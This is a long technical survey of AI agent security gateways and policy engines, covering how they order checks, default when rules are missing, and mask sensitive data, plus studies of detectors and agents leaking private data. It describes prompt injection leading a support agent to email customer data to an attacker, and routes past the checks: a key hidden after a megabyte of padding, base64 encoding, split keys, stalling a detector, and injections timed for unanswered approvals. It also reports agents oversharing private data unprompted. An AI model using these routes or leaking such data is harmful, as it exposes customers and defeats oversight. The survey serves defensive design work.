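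The budget stage is unusual among these designs. It treats spending as a security matter because a manipulated or malfunctioning agent can run up costs quickly without breaking any other rule. When an agent exceeds its budget, the gateway denies the request and, if the policy specifies it, suspends the agent.

### Netskope: an early permission skips the later checks

The AI Gateway of the security company Netskope has three sections of rules, and Netskope's *Policy Actions* gives their order as access control, DLP and guardrails against attacks. Each section works by first match, and a rule can have one of four actions:

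- Allow permits the traffic and ends all further checking.
- Monitor records the traffic and continues with the next rule.
- Block ends the connection.
- Replace ends the connection and returns a prepared message.

If no rule in any section matches, the gateway allows the traffic.

An "allow" match in one section ends the checks in all three. If an administrator adds an access-control rule that allows the support agent to use the mail server, the gateway sends the agent's email without checking it for identity numbers, access keys or signs of injection. For this reason, Netskope warns administrators to check the order of their rules after adding an "allow".

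This is easier to get wrong because traffic that matches no rule passes by default. An "allow" rule therefore affects the outcome only by cancelling rules further down. An administrator used to firewalls that deny by default might add one just to get the agent working, which would switch off two sections of protection.

The gateway evaluates prompts, responses and tool calls as separate events, which limits the harm an "allow" match can cause. If an "allow" rule matches the customer's message, the email that the agent later proposes still goes through all three sections.

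The fixed order also affects what the security team learns. If a DLP rule blocks the support agent's email because of the access key, the guardrails never examine that email. The team knows that the agent tried to send a key, but gets no guardrail finding to suggest why.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification: findings come first

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) describes a policy engine and relies on the agent's own software, called the host, to enforce its decisions. The host calls the engine at eight points: when a session starts and ends, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after every model call and tool call. ACS keeps no state between these points, so the host has to supply everything the policy might need, including what the agent has already read.

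Under the *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, each check of a request begins by running the detectors that the company has chosen. A detector may be a classifier, a language model or an outside service. The toolkit calls detectors annotators because ACS attaches their findings to the request as annotations. A single policy then reads the annotations together with the tool's name, its arguments and the rest of the context, and returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to a person, or transform. AEGIS, another engine for tool calls, also scans before it decides.

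A policy in ACS can use an injection finding together with the recipient. No stage in AIP or AI Agent Assembly can use an injection finding, because both scan text for patterns of sensitive data.

ACS has no built-in rule of precedence, so the company writes one into its policy, which may be in Cedar or in Rego, another policy language. *Tutorial 55* has a short Rego policy with one rule that denies email to an outside domain and another that redacts a tracking token. No example in the tutorial triggers both. If an email did, the two rules would give the verdict two different values, which Rego treats as an error. ACS turns errors into denials, so it would block the email. But if a policy combined "escalate outside email" with "redact identity numbers" in the same way, the agent could never send an outside email containing an identity number, even with a person's consent.

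#### Can ACS hold an email and mask it?

A verdict has one `decision` field, so a policy cannot choose both "escalate" and "transform", but it might still be able to escalate an email with a change attached. Agent Governance Toolkit describes the `transform` part of a verdict as optional and "required only for transform decisions", which doesn't rule out including it in an escalation but doesn't guarantee that the host would apply it. The toolkit treats its full specification as the single authority on such questions, so a company should check it before relying on this behavior.

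An earlier form of ACS seems to have kept redaction separate from the verdict. Microsoft announced it with four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate) "plus redaction effects", which resembles the two-part decision that masking needs. The version in the toolkit removed these effects and made transformation a separate verdict.

A company can probably get the same result by using two of the eight moments. One policy would mask the identity number in the model's response before the host acts on it. A second would escalate the masked call before the tool runs, so the approver would see what the mail server sends. This works only if the host includes the proposed call in what it submits at the first moment.

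ACS is in public preview, so its details may change. OWASP, a non-profit software security group, has a separate project with the same initials, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. It defines how agent platforms expose hooks to outside software and how safety policies can act through them. The two overlap enough that "ACS-compliant" in a product's advertising could refer to either.

### The designs side by side

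Some smaller or narrower engines make other choices. ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* describes a library that follows "most restrictive wins". Its rules have priorities, but these only determine which rule the engine reads first. They could mislead an administrator, because a high-priority permission does not override a low-priority ban.

Frontegg's *Policies* describes a gateway that checks the user's identity and role, then applies the first matching policy. A policy can deny a call, require approval, or require the user to log in again more securely. No policy can simply allow a call, so Frontegg avoids the problem with early permissions in Netskope's design. It still has a milder version of that problem, because if an approval policy comes before one that denies the same call, the gateway never applies the denial, and an approver can allow a call the company meant to ban.

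Wazuh's *Policy model* covers prompts to language models and their responses. Access rules come first and use only facts such as the user, the device and the time. The content detectors run next, and the most severe action among block, redact and log takes effect. When redaction rules mark overlapping text, Wazuh merges the marked passages and replaces them once. This solves the problem of conflicting masks from the previous section, at least for engines that use plain redaction.

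| Design | Order of checks | Precedence | Place of masking | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIP, documentation | Identity, method, tool, rate, paths, arguments, approval, scan | Any failed check denies | After approval, and again on the result | Deny |
| Cao and Arango Gutierrez | Token, tool, tool's rule, arguments, scan, approval | Any failed check denies; first match among scan rules | Before approval, but held calls may skip it | Deny |
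| AI Agent Assembly | Hours, network, tool, rate, approval, scan, budget | Most restrictive wins | After the approval stage | Deny if there is no policy at all |
| Netskope | Access control, DLP, guardrails | First match | No masking action | Allow |
| Microsoft, ACS | Detectors, then one policy | Set by the policy's author | In the verdict, before the tool runs | Set by the author (allow in the tutorial) |
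| ai-tool-guard | Optional outside engine, then built-in rules | Most restrictive wins | No masking verdict | Allow |
| Frontegg | Identity, role, policies | First match | No masking action | Allow |
| Wazuh | Access rules, then content detectors | Access rules in order, then most severe wins | After all detectors have run | Log and allow |

### The support agent's email in two designs

AI Agent Assembly and ACS treat findings in nearly opposite ways. In this example, as before, a detector has reported a likely prompt injection.

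In AI Agent Assembly, the agent passes stage 1 because it proposes the email during working hours. Stage 2 doesn't apply because it covers network requests, and this is a tool call. The policy allows `send_email`, and the agent is within its rate limit. If the company has no approval condition for outside addresses, the email reaches the credential scan.

The scanner looks for known types of secret, such as the keys of large cloud providers, database addresses and private encryption keys. If the company's access key matches one of these types, the gateway replaces it with a label. Identity numbers are not on the built-in list, so the number stays in the email unless the company has added a pattern for it. The agent is within its budget, and the gateway allows the call, which sends the customer's name and identity number to a possible attacker. The injection finding does not affect this result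 because no stage uses it.

In ACS, the outcome depends on the policy. The company could arrange its rules from strictest to mildest, as in this Rego sketch, where `masked` stands for the redacted body:

```
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny"} if {
  input.annotations.injection.found
} else := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
  not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@company.example")
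} else := {"decision": "transform", "transform": masked} if {
  input.annotations.dlp.found
}
```

The injection detector runs first and attaches its finding. The first condition is true, so ACS returns "deny". The host blocks the email, so the number and the key stay inside the company.

Suppose the injection detector misses the attack. The address is outside the company, so the policy escalates the email and never reaches the third rule. The approver receives the original text, and if she accepts it, the mail server sends the number and the key. Under this policy, masking can apply only to internal email, where the company needs it least. Each rule looks sensible on its own and would pass a separate test.

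The sketch is also weak because a company has to select its detectors separately for each of the eight moments. If it forgets to select the injection detector for tool calls, the annotation does not exist, Rego treats the first condition as not met, and the ban has no effect. No error appears. Cedar has the same gap with missing scores, and the same remedy works here. The policy should deny the action when the finding is absent.

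### When there is no policy or no matching rule

If AI Agent Assembly finds no policy for an agent, it denies everything the agent proposes. AIP denies any tool that the company has not listed. Netskope, Frontegg and ai-tool-guard allow any action that no rule covers, and ai-tool-guard's documentation advises adding a final rule that denies everything else.

A developer might connect the support agent to a new tool that exports customer records and forget to tell the security team. AIP blocks the tool until somebody adds it to the list, so the developer notices within minutes. If the default were "allow", the tool would work immediately and nobody would have a reason to look at the policy.

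Defaults can also differ within one engine. AI Agent Assembly fails closed when the whole policy is missing, so it denies the action. But it treats a condition that refers to missing information as not met, so a ban with such a condition does not apply and the rule fails open. The documentation presents this difference as deliberate, but a company that has read only the words "fail-closed" could easily overlook it.

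### When nobody answers an approval request

AIP lets each implementation decide how long to wait for a person to respond, and its documentation uses 30 seconds as an example. If the person does not respond, AIP returns an error to the agent. Cao and Arango Gutierrez set a default of 300 seconds, after which the proxy denies the call. ACS requires the host to block an escalated action if no approval system is available.

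Cao and Arango Gutierrez also let a company choose "allow" as the result when an approval request goes unanswered, but recommend it only for harmless tools with little impact. Using this setting for `send_email` would defeat the purpose of asking, because an attacker who can choose when the agent reads a planted instruction could send it at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to answer, and receive the email five minutes later.

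Denial can also cause problems. A thirty-second limit is reasonable for a developer sitting at the computer where the agent runs, but a support manager with other work will miss many requests. Customers will wait, and the manager will be tempted to approve whatever appears without reading it.

### When the engine only monitors

A new policy will usually block some legitimate work, so many engines can record their decisions without enforcing them. In AIP's monitor mode, the proxy logs a violation and forwards the call, but still enforces rate limits. According to the documentation, proxies should show a warning if monitor mode is on in production.

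The Internet-Draft is less clear about this. Cao and Arango Gutierrez define monitor mode as forwarding calls regardless of violations, but in their sequence of steps only the tool-list check depends on the mode. A developer who followed the sequence literally would build a monitor mode that forwards calls to unlisted tools but still denies calls with bad arguments. A company testing a new policy in this mode could interrupt service to its customers.

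In Netskope, monitoring is an action set on individual rules. The gateway logs the match and continues, so an administrator can try out one new rule while the others remain in force. This seems safer than switching the whole engine to monitoring, which would suspend the protection against injection just to try out one DLP rule.

In Wazuh, an access rule can limit a device to logging, and then no content rule can block anything on it. Wazuh's example is a laptop that the company does not manage. If an employee pastes an access key into a chatbot on that laptop, the engine detects it and the console marks the event as "Shadow", but the key is still sent. A company that trusts such laptops less than its own might prefer to deny them access altogether, which the same model also allows.

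### When the content is too large to scan

Scanning takes time, so engines limit how much text they examine. If content exceeds one megabyte, AIP by default scans the first megabyte, logs a warning and forwards the whole content. Companies can change this limit. AI Agent Assembly sets a limit of 64 KiB for each field that might hold a secret, and its runtime replaces the whole of any larger field with `[REDACTED:OVERSIZED]`.

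An attacker can easily exploit AIP's rule. The planted instruction tells the agent to put the access key after a megabyte of harmless text in a message. The scanner examines only the harmless text and finds nothing, so the key leaves the company. The warning in the log helps only if somebody reads it, and by then the attacker has the key. A language model would need a long time to write a megabyte of text, but an agent that can attach a file or run a script does not have to.

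AI Agent Assembly's rule closes this gap but can also redact legitimate content. 64 KiB of plain English is roughly 10,000 words, so ordinary replies to customers are safe, but a long report or an exported table might not be. The action still continues after the redaction, so a customer who asked for her full account history would receive an email whose body is just `[REDACTED:OVERSIZED]`, and the agent might report the task as complete.

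Refusing the call and giving the reason would avoid both problems, since the agent could then send the content in smaller parts and the engine could scan each one. Cao and Arango Gutierrez provide something close to this, a maximum length for each argument. If the company sets this maximum below the scanner's limit, the proxy denies any call with a longer argument before it reaches the scanner, unless the call skips the length check on its way to approval.

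A scanner may miss part of a text because of its encoding as well as its size. AIP can decode base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, but this option is off by default. With default settings, the scanner misses an access key in base64 that it would recognise in its usual form.

### When the detector does not answer in time

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, can consult an outside threat detector before every tool call. Microsoft requires the detector to respond in less than 1,000 milliseconds; otherwise, the agent treats the missing answer as "allow" and runs the tool. Microsoft's developer instructions include an example much like the support case, in which an agent is about to email a customer with a hidden copy to `hacker@evil.com`. If the detector took 1.1 seconds to flag that address, the agent would send the email anyway.

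Microsoft's documents are not fully consistent on whether a company can choose what happens when the detector is late or returns an error. The administrator guide, which is preview documentation, describes a setting that lets the agent respond by default but can be changed to block the query. A note further down the same page doesn't mention this choice and says the agent runs the tool if the detector hasn't responded within one second. Microsoft's announcement of the feature also says the agent assumes approval.

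CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for a detector that connects to this interface, supports the first version, in which, after one second, Copilot Studio applies the behaviour the administrator has configured. The unqualified statements elsewhere probably describe the default. An administrator who selects "block" should still test it with a detector set to answer late.

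The default is defensible because, if late answers meant "block", a failure of the detector's servers would stop all the company's agents, including those that only look up opening hours. The staff who answer the phones would not accept this, even if security staff might. The setting applies to a whole environment, which may contain many agents, so a company cannot use it to block `send_email` but allow a harmless search when the detector answers late. It could, however, put its riskiest agents in a separate environment.

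With an open default, a tool call runs if the detector is late, so an attacker can try to get past the detector by slowing it down as well as by finding wording it misses. Copilot Studio sends the detector the recent conversation and the results of earlier tools, and an attacker who controls some of that text may be able to make it long. Calls can also go unchecked without an attack. If a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and the detector is late for 0.5% of them, 50 calls a day run without a check.

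Other designs fail closed. In AIP, a proxy can consult a central server for its decisions, and Arango sets a five-second limit, after which the proxy denies every request by default. The company can instead allow all requests, which Arango advises against, or use a copy of the policy stored with the proxy. The stored copy seems best for most companies, since the fixed rules still work while the server is down. In ACS, an error in running the policy leads to a denial. According to Microsoft's announcement, so does a failure to collect evidence from detectors, although another Microsoft product allows requests by default when a detector fails.

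Even when the detector answers in time, its answer can also have less effect than the company expects. Copilot Studio accepts only "block" or "do not block" for the whole tool call. CrowdStrike's detector can mask sensitive data in other settings, but in Copilot Studio a masking rule only reports what it found and allows the call. If a company kept its existing rule to mask identity numbers, the numbers would appear as findings in its reports but would still be sent in the emails. To prevent that, the company would have to change the rule to "block", which would stop those replies from reaching customers.

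## Experiments on finding and masking sensitive data

A masking rule can only replace sensitive data that a detector has found. Researchers have measured how often detectors miss such data, how much masking harms an agent's work, and whether people can still be identified after masking.

### How detectors find sensitive values

The simplest detectors match patterns, such as nine digits with two hyphens, so they make mistakes like the one with the support agent's ticket number. A checksum removes most of these false matches for some kinds of number. Payment cards use the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card is divisible by 10, so only about one random number in ten passes. American social security numbers have no check digit, so a detector has to rely on nearby words such as "ID"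 or "ticket".

Many providers begin their access keys with a fixed prefix, such as `ghp_` for one type of GitHub token. A scanner can search for that prefix quickly, then check the length and characters of what follows. This produces few false alarms, but it can't find a password that somebody made up. Broader patterns find more secrets but also flag many harmless strings. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested using a language model to review the candidates that such patterns produced, with code from 818 GitHub repositories. Fine-tuned models greatly reduced the false alarms. Such a reviewer can only reject candidates, so it can't recover secrets that the patterns missed.

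Names have no fixed format, so a named-entity model learns from labelled text to recognise people, places and organisations by their context. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines such a model with pattern matching. A general language model can find the same entities from a written description and can also identify passages that reveal an illness, but it is slower and more expensive.

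### Precision and recall

Two measures describe a detector's errors:

`precision = correct findings / all findings`

`recall = correct findings / all sensitive values present`

Suppose a batch of emails contains 20 sensitive values and the detector marks 24 passages, 18 of them correctly. Its precision is 75% (18 of 24) and its recall is 90% (18 of 20). The two values it misses leave the company, and masking replaces six harmless passages with labels. Many papers report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (here 82%), which is a poor guide when leaking a key does far more harm than masking a harmless passage.

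Precision also depends on how common sensitive data is. Take a detector that flags 95% of sensitive messages and 1% of harmless ones. If half of 10,000 messages are sensitive, as they might be in a benchmark, its precision is about 99%. If only 100 are sensitive, it raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its precision falls to 49%. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) deals with this by allowing each detector false alarms on only 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations and comparing recall at that setting. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

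### One detector on six kinds of text

Many studies include Presidio, so its results show how much a score depends on the test. The six studies below ran their tests on documents, not agents.

Presidio did best in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), which used a single sample workflow that turns résumés into profiles. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), it did best on numbers with a fixed format. It mistook mathematical notation for personal data in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) and struggled with names in the accident reports of *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026). *PIIBench* (2026) combined several existing data sets, and *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) covered 25 languages.

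| Study | What Presidio had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Redacting Personal Data* | All personal data in the workflow | Recall 100% |
| *Mind the Gap* | Social security numbers and IP addresses | Recall 100% |
| *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* | Personal data in tutoring sessions | Recall up to 78%, precision 23–25% |
| *An Agentic Workflow* | Names | Recall 68%, precision 51% |
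| Vats and colleagues | The most sensitive types of data | Recall 7% |
| *PIIBench* | 23 card numbers | Recall 0% |

The zero is surprising because Presidio has a recogniser for card numbers. One possible explanation is that invented card numbers often fail the Luhn check, so a detector that enforces it ignores them. If so, the test penalised Presidio for a feature that would help it on real cards.

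Vats and colleagues had a language model write 13,427 records containing fictional personal data of 51 types. They labelled each item by its sensitivity and by whether the text gave it in full, in part (initials, or the last four digits of a number) or in disguised form. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records. Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items but only 7% of the most sensitive, a group that includes religion, illness and date of birth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the most sensitive items. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

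These figures probably exaggerate Presidio's weakness in ordinary use. It detected almost no instances of many of the 51 types, which suggests that it wasn't set up to detect them. Vats and colleagues also warn that generated text may state a religion or an illness more plainly than real people do.

In *Mind the Gap*, a Qwen language model missed 22.3% of names in text that differed from the familiar test set, while the much simpler spaCy found 95.1% of them. In *Redacting Personal Data*, patterns alone missed every name that the developers hadn't listed in advance. A sensible company would use patterns for numbers and a trained model for names. The fastest such combination in that study took about 13 milliseconds, while the language-model call it protected took roughly nine seconds.

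### Twenty values in one message

Recall describes single values, but one email can contain many. Suppose the support agent sends a customer record with 20 sensitive values, and the detector finds each with probability 0.95. If the misses are independent, the probability that it finds all 20 is:

`0.95^20 ≈ 0.36`

So about 64% of such messages leak at least one value, even though the detector misses only one value per message on average. To mask every value in 95% of the messages, the detector would need a recall of about 99.74%.

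Misses are rarely independent. A detector that fails on one Thai name will probably fail on the next. Suppose 90% of messages are in a familiar style, where recall is 0.99, and 10% are in an unfamiliar one, where it is 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the chance of masking a whole message rises:

`0.9 × 0.99^20 + 0.1 × 0.59^20 ≈ 0.74`

The detector still misses one value per message on average, but correlation concentrates the misses, so a message in the unfamiliar style leaks about eight of its 20 values. In the extreme case, the detector finds either every value in a message or none, and 5% of messages leak completely. Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of messages that leak, but expose more data from customers who write in the unfamiliar style.

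If the same value occurs several times, the detector needs to find only one copy. The masking software can then search for the exact text and replace the others, which takes little extra work.

### Secrets in tool results

Most secret scanners search stored code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of security in AI-assisted programming, points out that an agent can also expose a secret in temporary, unsaved output that repository scanners don't check.

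Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, found an access key exposed in their own session logs. An agent had listed the programs running on a computer, and one line contained the key inside a longer command. The key became part of the text sent to the model provider and stayed there for later turns. A scanner that expects `api_key=` followed by a value would easily miss it.

Xia and Park also tested masking on 200 synthetic agent sessions with 852 planted credentials. Ordinary typed placeholders, such as a label that reads "API key" plus a code, left 200 credentials (23.5%) exposed, exactly the number they had split into pieces. SlotGuard, their own system, stores protected values throughout a session and links later fragments to them, and it leaked none. This result is encouraging for the split-key attack described earlier, but SlotGuard makes these links by keywords and patterns, and Xia and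 Park don't claim that it would recognise a paraphrase.

### What agents disclose without being attacked

Detection tests check whether a system can identify sensitive data in a given text. Other studies give agents a task and check whether they disclose more information than the task requires.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and GitLab, a site for sharing code. It checked whether the agents practised data minimisation, which means using sensitive information only if the task needs it. In one task, the agent had to read a conversation and then comment on a colleague's code. It correctly approved the code, but its comment also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence. Without special precautions, most of the agents leaked sensitive information in 12% to 46% of tasks, although nobody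 was attacking them.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove unneeded information before the agent started, but this was ineffective. Adding a privacy instruction with worked reasoning to the agent's prompt reduced leaks considerably with little loss in task performance, though such an instruction has the same limits as any rule in a prompt.

Newer models still leak protected information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other applications. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4%. Both completed at least 97% of their tasks. *Capable but Careless* (2026) studied 15 agents that operate a computer and found that leak rates differed by more than 80 percentage points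 between agents of similar ability. A high task success rate is therefore very little evidence that an agent protects privacy.

For *AgentCIScope*, Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that create opportunities to overshare, such as asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked, so the rates don't estimate everyday leakage. The comparisons between agents and the results of repeated runs are more useful than the rates themselves. The researchers ran each task five times. If each run of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had leaked independently with probability 0.325, about 86% of tasks would have had at least one leak, but only 46.0% did. The failures clustered on the same tasks, much like the correlated misses in the 20-value example.

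### When the meaning is sensitive

Guo and colleagues also counted leaks by type of information. On average across the 12 agents, card details leaked in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, while booking details leaked in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Card details and social security numbers, which leaked less often, are also the easiest for pattern detectors to find, so adding a detector to such an agent helps least with booking details and personal preferences.

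A customer might write, "I've been too weak to go out since the chemotherapy started, so please bring the parcel to my door." The sentence contains no names or numbers. A language model can classify it as medical, but how it should be handled depends on who receives it. The courier needs the request but not the reason. Masking "chemotherapy" would still reveal that the customer is ill, and masking the whole sentence would remove the request. The agent would have to write a new sentence for the courier instead of masking the original.

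Ordinary details can also identify a person after their name has been removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. They removed the names from the transcripts and asked language-model agents, most of which could search the web, to identify the people. The five best agents identified 47% to 48% of them.

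Wen and Li then tested defences against 12 attackers on 143 of these transcripts. Masking with Presidio reduced the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of transcripts. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a combination of job, project and time period contains few names to mask. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones reduced the average success rate to 34.2%. The false facts might be acceptable in a research archive, but a support agent can't send them in a reply.

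The 85.3% after masking compares with 100% before it, because Wen and Li chose the 143 transcripts from those that at least one of the same attackers had already identified. The people had also described themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to their own websites, so most of a company's customers would be harder to find. Still, the company shouldn't call its tickets anonymous just because it has removed the names.

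### What masking costs the agent

Stronger masking can also stop the agent from doing its work. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared masking methods on written questions, without agents or tools. On a set of long reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with consistent stand-ins and 0.52 with plain redaction. With redaction, the model cannot tell one suspect in a murder mystery from another.

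Consistent stand-ins did not always help. On questions that require combining facts from several retrieved documents, the same model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Some of the damage came from needless masking, as in a question about solar eclipses where the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered locations and the model chose the wrong answer. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference. All five models in the study are now old, so the ranking of methods is more likely to hold for newer models than the scores are.

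For agents, plain redaction can be far worse. Xia and Park gave four models 200 synthetic tasks involving files and commands, and changed only how the sensitive values appeared in the text:

| Method | Tasks completed, by model |
|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5–100% |
| Plain redaction | 2.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 20.5–38.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5–100% |

An agent can't open a file whose path has been replaced with `PATH`. SlotGuard hides the user's name and the document's title but keeps the folder structure and the `.pdf` extension, and it replaces a key with an invented one of the same format. The typed placeholders were also reversible but scored low, which suggests that preserving structure mattered apart from reversibility. However, the tasks depend unusually heavily on paths and keys, so a support agent that mostly writes prose should lose less from redaction.

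### Restoring the real value at execution

Even a perfect stand-in fails when a tool needs the real value. The company's identity-checking service, for example, cannot use `CUSTOMER-0417`. Usually, the model works with the stand-in, and the enforcement point restores the real value just before the call runs. The agent proposes `check_identity("CUSTOMER-0417")`, the service receives 987-65-4321, and the model never sees the number.

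Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, tested agents that wrote queries for a database of hospital records, using earlier queries as examples. Local software replaced the patient identifiers before anything went to an outside model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents answered 84.17% of the questions correctly when the software restored the identifiers and 4.83% when it did not. A protected value reached the provider in at most 1% of these trials, compared with 78.5% without protection.

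Choosing how much text to replace was harder. Replacing whole fields reduced the agents' success rate to 52.33%, because the fields also contained instructions that the model needed. Replacing only the sensitive words kept those instructions, but in a second test, on searches in an online shop, it exposed a protected value in up to 12% of trials, compared with 0.67% when replacing whole fields.

Restoring values safely requires several things:

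- **A store that the model cannot read.** The table linking stand-ins to values contains everything that masking was meant to hide, so it needs at least as much protection as the customer database.
- **Exact recognition of stand-ins.** Models sometimes invent placeholders, and *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) counts these separately in its benchmark. The enforcement point should refuse a stand-in that it did not issue. SlotGuard rejected all 64 forged or invalid attempts in one test, but in another set of 24 difficult inputs it let through a path to a private login key.
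- **A check of the destination.** A manipulated agent could email `CUSTOMER-0417` to an attacker, and the enforcement point would helpfully fill in the real number. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard cannot stop theft by prompt injection. The policy has to say which tool, recipient and argument may receive each value, and it has to treat the stand-in as an identity number even though a pattern for nine digits no longer matches it.
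- **Masking of the results.** The identity-checking service may repeat the number in its answer. When Li and colleagues masked the first request but not what the tools returned, protected values reached the provider in up to 22.67% of the shop trials.

In *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), 51.0% of protected values were readable in the text given to the agent when the software restored them during planning, compared with 1.6% when it waited until the final step.

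A model can't compare two masked dates of birth. *AOHP* (2026), a design for agents built into an operating system, has a trusted program make such comparisons. The agent submits a request with placeholders, and the program checks the policy, asks the user for approval if necessary and compares the values. If the result is sensitive, the agent gets another placeholder.

Access keys suit this approach especially well because an agent rarely needs to know a key to use it. A separate program can add the key to the request. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* still lists such arrangements as an open research problem.

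### From the test to a live system

Nearly all the agent studies here used invented data, because researchers who plant 852 credentials can count how many the software missed. A company can't do this with its real email, since it doesn't know how many secrets the email contains. Its key formats and customers' habits may also differ from anything in the test data.

When *Mind the Gap* tested the Qwen model on unfamiliar text, recall fell from 0.917 to 0.787 while precision hardly changed, from 0.925 to 0.920. A security team that judged the detector by the quality of its alerts would not have noticed that it was missing more sensitive data.

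Attackers are mostly absent from these tests as well. Xia and Park did not test whether a capable attacker could reconstruct hidden values from the surrounding text, and the tasks in *AgentDAM* involve no attacker.

A company can learn more about its detector by having people label a random sample of its own traffic, including messages in which the detector found nothing. The sample needs to be large. Even if it contains 300 sensitive values and the detector finds them all, the company can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. If the detector missed 1% of values, with independent errors, 18% of messages containing 20 values would still leak at least one.

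## Experiments on enforcing policies over agent actions

After a detector reports its findings, the policy engine has to stop harmful calls without blocking too much legitimate work. An experiment therefore needs to measure both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal, and utility, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes. Either number can mislead on its own, because an engine that denies every call scores zero on both. Several of the studies below report only one of these measures.

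### A perfect score on 48 attacks

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested an engine that intercepts each tool call and processes it in three stages:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If it has to stop early, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, prompt injection and personal data.
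3. It checks the call against the company's policies.

In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues publish, the engine blocks any call that violates a policy, holds a call for human review if the scan rates it high-risk, and allows all other calls.

AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in the test and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, measured over 1,000 calls on a local installation. Models usually take at least a second to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

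A perfect score on 48 attacks does not mean that the miss rate is zero. If the engine misses each attack independently with probability *p*, the chance of no misses in 48 attacks is (1 − *p*)^48. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

`(1 − p)^48 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.06`

If an engine misses no attacks in *n* attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). The test result is therefore consistent with an engine that misses about 6% of attacks.

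The result is weaker still for individual categories. Only two of the 48 attacks tried to send a large amount of data to an outside address, and catching both is consistent with a miss rate as high as 78%. None of the 48 attacks tried to leak personal data, although the scanner has patterns for detecting such leaks.

Even the 6% figure is valid only if the 48 attacks are a random sample of those a company will face. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from documented techniques, which the scanner's patterns also target, so the test was probably easier than real use. They acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. A detector's measured protection also falls when attackers adapt to it.

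The false-alarm rate is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.6%, but it also depends on the sample. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained an "OR" condition, so the rate would be much higher for an agent that writes reports from a database and might be zero for one that never queries a database. At a rate of 1.2%, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would have 120 needless interruptions each day.

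The support agent might fare worse than these figures suggest. In one published example, AEGIS holds an email containing a social security number and a card number, and it also counts the recipient's email address, the only address in the example, as personal data. If an address alone were enough for a hold, every reply to a customer would have to wait for a person. The scanner's pattern for social security numbers also skips any number beginning with 9, because no valid one does, so it would miss 987-65-4321. AEGIS might still hold the email because of the access key.

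### Policies that help an agent do its job

Some experiments on agent policies involve no attacker and only measure whether the policies help the agent complete more tasks. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) tested the policy system of CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, on 27 customer-care and 26 business-process tasks. Policies raised the success rate by 15 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and task set. GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 28.5% to 66.2% on the business tasks, but its token use more than tripled.

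CUGA can block a forbidden request before the agent starts work and can hold a risky call until a person approves it. These functions probably contributed little to the gains. In a more detailed test on the business tasks, Shlomov and colleagues added five policies in two steps, and the success rate rose from 46.2% to 78.2%. According to the appendix, four of the policies give the agent written instructions, and the fifth adds warnings to the descriptions of unreliable tools. None of them prevents a call. The test therefore shows that guidance helps an agent, but it provides little evidence about enforcement.

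The five policies also address mistakes that the agent had made on the same 26 tasks. One gives instructions for calculating an average, and it fixed a single task that required one. The improvement on new tasks would probably be smaller.

CUGA's blocking functions are shown only in a demonstration, in which the system blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. When the presenters assume that a reworded request has got past this guard, the approval step pauses the resulting command. The demonstration shows that the two layers can work together, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

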